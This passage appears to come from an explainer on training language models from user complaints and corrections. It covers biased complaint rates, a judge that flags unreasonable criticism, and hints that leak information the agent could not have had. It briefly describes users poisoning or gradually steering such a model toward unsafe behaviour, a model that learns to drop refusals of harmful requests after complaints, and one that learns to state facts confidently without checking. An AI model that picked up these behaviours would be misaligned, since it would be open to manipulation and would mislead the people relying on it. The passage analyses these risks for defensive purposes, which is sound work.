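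A vocal minority can also outweigh the majority. Suppose 70% of users prefer long answers and 30% prefer short ones. Those who prefer short answers complain about 60% of the long ones they get, while the others complain about 20% of the short ones. Long answers draw complaints 18% of the time (30% of 60%), and short answers 14% of the time (70% of 20%). A model trained on complaints learns to write short answers, although most users prefer long ones. Praise would correct this if satisfied users gave it, but the Qwen Team's engineers rarely did.

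Some complaints are unfair, so the Qwen Team's judge records what the user expressed separately from whether the criticism was reasonable. If the assistant follows an instruction exactly and the user still rejects the result, the judge marks the message as negative but unreasonable. A training program could leave such messages out. But the judge can also be wrong, and it may be biased toward an assistant that resembles it.

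Other users may try to do harm. Wang and colleagues warn that misleading corrections or malicious instructions could poison a model that learns from them directly, and that a personal model may absorb private information which an attacker could try to extract. Kleine Buening and colleagues note that their method doesn't distinguish well-meant feedback from manipulation, so a user could gradually steer a model towards unsafe behaviour. They suggest adding principles to the prompt used to interpret feedback, which might lead the teacher to reject some requests. Without such principles, a model that refuses a harmful request could still learn from the user's complaint about the refusal.

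Even an honest correction can teach the wrong behavior if it contains information the agent could not have had. Suppose the pharmacist replies, "maternity has moved to the third floor". With that hint, the teacher gives "third" a high probability, and the student learns to write it without looking anything up. This does no harm until the ward moves again, but the student may also learn to state locations confidently when it should check.

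In their experiments with software tools, Wang and colleagues told the judge to keep hints short and abstract and to leave out any numbers or results that appeared only after the agent had acted. Their instructions for personal agents were looser: they told the judge not to treat a tool's output as something the agent should already have known, but set no such limit on facts in a user's reply. A safer hint for the pharmacist's message would be "look up the ward's current location before scheduling a delivery".
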